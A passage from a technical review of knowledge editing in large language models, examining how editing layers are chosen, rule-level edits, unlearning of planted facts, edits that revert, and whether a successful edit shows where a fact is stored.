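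The correlation of 0.98 does not contradict the near-zero correlations in GPT-J, because it compares averages for different layers, while they compare facts at the same layer. The high value is also less surprising than it seems, because neighbouring windows share three of their four layers, and two smooth curves that both decline towards the end of a model will correlate strongly.

Park and Jo therefore chose their layers by testing edits. For Llama 3 8B, they selected layers 1 to 4 instead of the usual 4 to 8. They also found a case where tracing was misleading about which token to edit, although Hase and colleagues had considered identifying tokens one of its successes. In the small model DiffuGPT-m, tracing effects were largest at the subject's first token, but edits there had an efficacy of 62%, compared with 91% at the last token.

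### A different layer for each fact

Like MOSE by Xu and colleagues, several recent methods nevertheless choose layers separately for each fact. *LOKI* (2026) gives priority to layers whose internal representations depend strongly on the output and weakly on the input. *HiEdit* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to choose layers. On Llama 3 8B, editing the layers HiEdit chose worked better than editing random ones, especially for preserving other facts and earlier edits. HiEdit tended to choose layers 20 and 24 for facts about music and layers 14 and 15 for facts about diseases, though this pattern comes from only 32 examples.

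Random layers are a weak baseline for a learned selector, which could beat them just by avoiding bad layers, without using any information about individual facts. To show that the choice of layers has to vary from fact to fact, one would need to compare the selector with the best fixed set of layers.

*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to this comparison, with edits to a version of Gemma3. Choosing layers for each input scored 96.0% on the edited inputs, compared with 95.2% for fixed layers chosen by tracing. It also scored 1.2 points higher on a finer-grained test of generalization, but 2.2 points lower on the standard one. These small, mixed differences are consistent with the finding that choosing layers for each input adds little when the fixed layer is already good.

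### Different layers for different forms of a rule

A rule is harder to edit than a single fact because the model can express it in several forms. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 200 rules from mathematics and physics, each written as a formula, a description and a numerical instance. One edit changes the formula for the geometric mean of two numbers from √(ab) to √(a + b). The model should then describe the geometric mean as the square root of the sum, and calculate that the geometric mean of 16 and 9 is 5.

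The team traced each form separately in four models. In GPT-J, the effects for formulas and descriptions peaked in layers 2 to 4, and the effects for instances peaked in layers 13 to 15. The two Qwen models showed nearly the same pattern. In Llama 3 8B, the peaks were in layers 7 to 9 and 15 to 16.

The tracing set contained 1,000 examples of each form, but these were 200 examples repeated five times, so the repetition added no new rules. It is also unclear whether the models could apply all the rules before editing. When asked for the geometric mean of 12 and 13, the unedited GPT-J multiplied the numbers but did not take the square root. Tracing the correct answer in such cases measures small changes in the probability of an answer the model would not produce.

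The resulting method, DMLE, uses MEMIT's update formula to edit a rule's formula and description together in the early layers, and its instances in the middle layers. The team measured rule understanding, which is whether all three forms reflect the edit, and instance portability, which is whether the model applies the new rule to other numbers. On average, DMLE beat the strongest alternative, stating the new rule in the prompt, by 50.2 points on rule understanding and 13.9 on instance portability.

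Most of DMLE's advantage in rule understanding does not come from its choice of layers. DMLE edited all three forms, while the ordinary editing methods in this comparison edited each form by itself. Further experiments on two models separate the effect of layer choice from the effect of editing all three forms.

| Version | Rule understanding: Qwen2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Instance portability: Qwen2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
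|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, one form at a time | 19.6 | 12.4 | 39.9 | 26.6 |
| All forms, usual layers, separate updates | 82.5 | 42.3 | 50.6 | 35.5 |
| All forms, usual layers, joint update | 84.3 | 43.0 | 51.4 | 37.3 |
| All forms, traced layers, separate updates | 84.9 | 44.3 | 63.9 | 40.4 |
| DMLE | 87.6 | 45.9 | 64.6 | 41.2 |

In Qwen2, editing all three forms at the usual layers raised rule understanding by 63 points. Moving the separate updates to the layers chosen by tracing added only 2.4 points. It raised instance portability more, by 13.3 points in Qwen2 and 4.9 in Llama 3.

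Even this gain does not show that tracing found the right layers. At the usual layers, the updates for all three forms change the same weights and can interfere with one another. Splitting them between any two groups of layers reduces that interference. The missing control would swap the groups, editing instances in the early layers and formulas and descriptions in the middle ones. If it did as well as DMLE, the gain would come from separating the forms.

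The study is compatible with the results for individual facts. It uses tracing to find average differences between kinds of prompt, so an editor who knows that a prompt is a formula does not have to trace that rule. The study is also compatible with a fixed golden layer for simple facts, since calculating with a rule may use later parts of the network than naming a city.

### The best layer depends on the purpose of the edit

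Choosing a layer "on average" also requires choosing a score. Datta and colleagues report which single layer was best by each measure. For CounterFact, with layers numbered from 0, the results were:

| Model | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Portability | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 18 | 18 | 47 | 15 | 16 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 4 | 15 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemma3 12B | 35 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

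Layer 47, the last layer of GPT-2 XL, probably has the best specificity because edits there hardly work. ROME's edits hardly worked in the last layer of GPT-J either. Selecting by specificity alone would pick a layer that is useless for editing, so Park and Jo left this score out of their selection.

The choice of layers may matter more for tests that few editing papers include. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that editing the components chosen by tracing often works no better than fine-tuning the whole model. They got better results by editing the MLP layers that add a fact to the subject's hidden state. To find these layers for athletes' sports, they trained simple classifiers to predict the correct sport from the hidden states after each layer, then picked the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose fastest. They fine-tuned about the same number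 of weights in these layers as in the components chosen by tracing.

With 16 or 64 athletes, only these edits carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where accuracy on the edited answer was more than 40% higher than with other ways of choosing components. The team also retrained the edited models on the original sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the original answers after edits guided by tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the layers found with classifiers. When the edit instead changed the sport of every athlete who played a given sport, such as basketball, most ways of choosing components did about equally well.

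Classifiers also detected less of the original sport in the hidden states after the edits to these layers. This evidence is less independent because the team chose the layers using the same kind of classifier. The multiple-choice and retraining results, which do not have this problem, suggest that knowing how a model assembles a fact can help us choose which layers to edit, even where the size of a layer's effect on the output does not help.

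## Does a successful edit show where knowledge is stored?

A successful edit doesn't by itself show where knowledge is stored, because changing a layer can change the model's answer even if the model stores the original fact somewhere else. Researchers have planted facts in known weights and then suppressed them about as well by changing other weights as by changing those. An edit is better evidence when it passes harder tests than producing the new answer, and the best edits to other weights fail those tests.

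### Three claims about a layer

Suppose an edit to layer 5 makes a model answer "baseball" for Michael Jordan. Three claims about this layer are easy to confuse:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Changing layer 5 can change the answer. | An edit to layer 5 succeeds. |
| The model uses layer 5 when it recalls that Jordan plays basketball. | Disrupting layer 5 in the unedited model makes "basketball" less likely, and restoring its normal output reverses this. |
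| Layer 5's weights encode the fact. | Copying these weights into an otherwise identical model that never learned the fact supplies it, and copying all the other weights does not. |

The first claim doesn't imply the other two. An edit to layer 5 could turn the hidden state of "Jordan" into the one the model normally has for Babe Ruth. The later layers would then produce "baseball", regardless of where the model stores Jordan's real sport. The edit would score well on CounterFact, because it would work on paraphrases and leave Kobe Bryant's sport alone. The model would also give Ruth's birthplace when asked for Jordan's, but CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts are about other people, so they wouldn't detect this.

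The second claim doesn't imply the third, because a layer may only pass on or reformat what earlier weights supplied. For the same reason, if a classifier can read "basketball" from the hidden state after layer 5, an earlier layer may have put it there. Causal tracing changes hidden states, not weights, so it is mainly evidence about the second claim.

### The best possible edit at random locations

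*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested how much a successful edit tells us about the location edited. It studied truthfulness instead of single facts, using Alpaca-7B and TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that people may answer wrongly because of common misconceptions.

The experiment started from an existing method called Inference-Time Intervention. This method trains a classifier on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to tell truthful answers from untruthful ones, and picks the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers. It then adds a vector to each chosen head's output, pointing from the average untruthful activation to the average truthful one. This made the model's answers more truthful. The same procedure on 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect, and the difference was highly significant (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), so the chosen heads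 appeared to have a special role in truthfulness.

But the procedure favours them. It computes the added vectors from the same activations that the classifiers use, so a head with a poor classifier may get a noisy vector. The random heads may have failed only because they received worse edits. Wang and Veitch therefore used training to search for the best edit at each location. For a question x with a truthful answer y⁺ and an untruthful answer y⁻, the training aims to make this quantity small:

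[log(p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x)) − log(p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x)) − 1/(2τ)]²

Here p is the edited model's probability and p₀ the original model's. The training raises the truthful answer relative to the untruthful one by a fixed amount, which τ sets. The edit itself is a rank-one adapter on W, the matrix that writes the heads' outputs o into the residual stream:

change in the residual stream = (aᵀo) × Wb

The vector b determines what the edit adds, and the number aᵀo determines how strongly. The team confined an edit to certain heads by setting b to zero for all the others.

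With these edits, the 16 chosen heads did about as well as training all the heads. But the random sets that had looked so poor before often did just as well. The team then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five matched training all the heads, although none of the five had an accurate classifier. At that rate, about 200 of the model's heads would each be enough alone, though a sample of 24 gives only a rough estimate. The chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which are scored by comparing the probabilities of given answers instead of judging what the model writes.

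The single-head edits aren't entirely local, because the team restricted b but not a. Each edit writes through one head, but its strength can still depend on all 32 heads in that layer. Truthfulness is also a broad tendency and may be easier to shift from many places than the answer to one question about one person. The study therefore doesn't show that every location works equally well for facts. Its more general lesson is that a comparison between locations is fair only if it uses the best edit for each one.

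### Every edited layer can produce the answer

Li and colleagues' directly computed changes nearly met this standard, with contribution scores close to 1.0 at every edited layer. If such a score showed that a layer stores the fact, every edited layer would have to store it. A model could well store a fact more than once, but these scores are not evidence that it does.

Because the experiment used simulated edits, the model's answer depended on the hidden state after the insertion and on how the later layers responded to it. The same hidden state after layer 4 would lead to the same answer whether layer 4's MLP weights held everything the model knows about Jordan or nothing. In Llama 3 8B, the search is also free to adjust 4,096 numbers to make one answer more probable, so a failure would have been more informative than a success.

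Real weight edits are not much better as evidence if they succeed nearly everywhere. By Bayes' rule, a success multiplies the odds that a layer stores the fact by

P(success if the layer stores it) / P(success if it does not)

Hase and colleagues found that ROME's average rewrite score in GPT-J was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Suppose, for illustration, that edits succeed 96% of the time at layers that don't store the fact. Success can then be at most 1/0.96, or about 1.04, times as likely at a layer that does store it. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that layer 5 stores the fact should raise this to no more than 21% after a successful edit there.

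### Removing facts from known weights

Nobody knows which weights hold an ordinary fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out that checking one localisation method against another is circular, because it only measures whether the two agree. The alternative is to plant facts in chosen weights. The next two studies did this to examine unlearning, which aims to stop a model from giving certain information without damaging the rest.

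Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, used 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors and chose 10% of them as the facts to forget. The experiment had three steps:

1. Train a model on the other 90%, with all weights free to change.
2. Pick 10% of the model's value vectors at random and train only these on the facts to forget. (Value vectors are the values in Geva and colleagues' account of MLP modules.) This is the target region.
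3. Unlearn those facts by changing only the target region, or only a different random 10% of the value vectors.

If effective unlearning required changing the weights that hold a fact, it should work better in the target region than in the other. The team compared the two regions using four unlearning methods, which range from lowering the answers' probability (WGA) to pushing hidden states in a random direction (RMU). The table gives the area under a curve of forgetting against retention, averaged over five runs; higher is better.

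| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: target region | Other region | OLMo 2 7B: target region | Other region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

Changing the wrong weights suppressed the facts about as well as changing the right ones. On one score, the wrong region did better in four of the eight comparisons. None of the differences was close to significant on that score or a second one (all p-values were above 0.3).

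This might have happened only because unlearning methods train on the model's outputs, which leaves many ways to succeed. To check, the team trained each region to reproduce, layer by layer, the MLP outputs of the model from step 1, which had never seen the facts. The other region got about as close as the target region did.

However, the experiment doesn't show which layers matter. The team drew both regions at random from the whole model, so each should contain about a tenth of the value vectors in every layer. The other region could therefore make up for the target region within the same layer. Planting the facts in a few layers and unlearning them in others would be a more relevant test for MEMIT.

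The team also didn't check whether the facts could come back, but Boglioni and colleagues did. They planted invented people's personal details in randomly scattered weights of two OLMo models, putting the details to be forgotten in 15% of the weights available for planting. They then measured how well each unlearning method's changes distinguished these weights from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, while a simple method restricted to the right weights scored 0.915.

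The team next retrained each model on other people's details and counted how many of the 100 forgotten people had details leaked in 200 attempts. The fewest email addresses leaked after unlearning with the informed method, while large portions came back after AlphaEdit. Finding the right weights may therefore help keep a fact from returning, even if it matters little for suppressing the answer.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the main comparison doesn't test the simple method on an equal number of random weights. Part of the advantage might come from changing only a small set of weights, whichever weights they are. For numeric details such as phone numbers, the best existing method also resisted the retraining as well as the informed one. The design nearly guarantees that AlphaEdit won't find the weights, because AlphaEdit changes whole matrices in a few layers and the planted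 details are in scattered single weights.

### When the original answer comes back

An edited model can pass the usual tests and still return to its original answer, which Xie and colleagues call superficial editing. They placed one of three kinds of text before the edited prompt: a short Wikipedia summary of the original answer, the original answer repeated several times, or a question that mentions the original fact. In one example, the edit changes Tim Cook's employer from Apple to the BBC, and the new prompt repeats "Apple" ten times before the part about Cook's employer.

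All the methods in the table had an efficacy of at least 94% in Llama 3 8B. The table shows how often, as a percentage, the edited model still gave the original answer.

| Method | After a Wikipedia summary | After repetition | After a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| PMET | 70.3 | 66.7 | 39.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

The team built the test set from cases in which a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND had already returned to the original answer, so these figures don't estimate how often edits fail in general. PMET and AlphaEdit weren't used to select the cases, yet they did worse than ROME and MEMIT on two of the three kinds of prompt.

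The original answer seems to enter in the late layers. In the early layers, the added text weakened the new answer at the subject's last token, but the original answer still ranked lower. Certain late attention heads then wrote the original answer at the prompt's last token.

The team also split these heads' output matrices into singular vectors, the separate directions a head's output can take. They projected the few directions that contributed most to the original answer onto the vocabulary. For one head in layer 27, after ROME edits, the top five tokens included the original answer 64% of the time and the new answer 5% of the time. They conclude that these directions encode the original knowledge.

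Copying could be a simpler explanation, because every prompt here contains the original answer. A head that copies words from earlier in the prompt would write "Apple" after ten repetitions of "Apple", whether or not the model still stores where Cook works. The singular vectors don't rule this out, since the head's input determines how strongly it uses each direction. One way to test this is to repeat the name of a company that Cook never worked for. If the model gave that company just as often, the prompts would mostly be testing copying.

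The mask that Holmov and colleagues trained is better evidence that the old fact survives an edit, because it restores original answers that the prompt doesn't mention. An edit can therefore have near-perfect efficacy without overwriting the original fact, so its success can't show that the model stored the fact in the edited layers.

### Harder tests

Defenders of the inference can reply that a good edit alters few weights, carries over to paraphrases and leaves other facts alone. It would be surprising if an edit at a location unrelated to the fact could do all of this, and comparisons with random or matched locations could show whether it can. This is a good argument, but its strength depends on what the tests detect.

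*ALOE* (2026) distinguishes what an edit writes from its address, meaning the hidden states that receive the change. An edit misses paraphrases if its address is too narrow and changes unrelated answers if it is too broad. In MEMIT, the key serves as the address. A token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so every paraphrase that begins with "Michael Jordan" produces the same key as the original prompt, while "Kobe Bryant" produces a different one. Good generalization and specificity therefore show that the layer's input identifies Jordan reliably. That may be true at many layers, including some whose weights contain nothing about sport.

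Guo and colleagues used harder tests and found that edits to the layers that look up a fact carried over to multiple-choice questions and resisted retraining. They also used suitable controls, including randomly chosen MLP modules with about the same number of trainable weights. On CounterFact, they identified and edited the MLP modules that feed the components that write the answer. These edits carried over best to paraphrases and multiple-choice questions, and did slightly less damage to similar facts.

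They argue that causal tracing tends to select components that extract the answer in one particular format, so the model can still reach the fact by other routes after these components are changed. After edits guided by tracing, classifiers could still predict an athlete's original sport from the early layers with almost 100% accuracy.

Success on such a test can be evidence that a layer stores the fact. If edits passed it 60% of the time at layers that store the fact and 20% of the time elsewhere (invented figures), a pass would raise a 20% chance of storage to 43%. But some locations may not have received their best edit, since the team tuned the training settings on three representative choices of components. Also, a layer that comes before the routes to different answer formats split will affect all of those formats, even if it only passes on information from earlier layers. The results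 are therefore better evidence that the fact passes through these layers than that their weights encode it.

### Moving the weights themselves

Copying weights between models tests encoding more directly. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-2 XL and a Llama 3 model, on 1,000 invented facts about which actors co-star in which films. They then ran the original model with fine-tuned weights swapped in at chosen tokens and modules. This changes only the computation at those points, unlike restoring a hidden state.

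Models performed nearly as well as the fully fine-tuned model when they used the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the prompt's last token. When they used those weights everywhere except at those tokens, their accuracy was near zero. For some models and sentences, one of the two positions was enough, so the models had two partly redundant ways of retrieving a new fact.

To separate the facts from the general skill of completing such sentences, the team also trained another model on sentences of the same form that didn't include the tested facts. For recall at the last token, attention weights from this second model were good enough, but the MLP weights in the final layers had to come from the model that had learned the facts. Fine-tuning therefore stored some of the information in late MLP modules, well after the layers that MEMIT usually edits.

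This is much closer to evidence of encoding than a successful edit is. However, the measure was lenient because it counted a fact as recalled if the right name was among the five most probable tokens. The method also needs a copy of the model from before it learned the fact. For facts from pre-training, researchers seldom have an earlier copy that is otherwise nearly the same, and models may store those facts differently from facts learned later.

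### What a falling contribution score shows

The falling contribution scores in Li and colleagues' experiment don't show that the early layers hold less of the fact. The first edited layer scored below 0.1 when it received a share of the edit, but close to 1.0 when its change was computed directly. Its weights were the same before both edits, so the low score can't be a measure of the knowledge they hold.

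The decline depends on the size of the shares and how they change on the way to the last edited layer. It doesn't show which weights produce the original answer, so layer 4 could get a low score even if it stored most of Llama 3's information about Jordan.

The experimenter also chooses where the decline starts. In GPT-2 XL, the team edited layers 13 to 17, and layer 17 scored close to 1.0 because it received the whole gap vector at the layer where the search had found it. If the team had searched at layer 20 and edited layers 16 to 20, layer 17 would have received only a quarter of the gap vector, three layers before the search layer. Its score would probably have been much lower, even though the facts stored in the model would have been the same.
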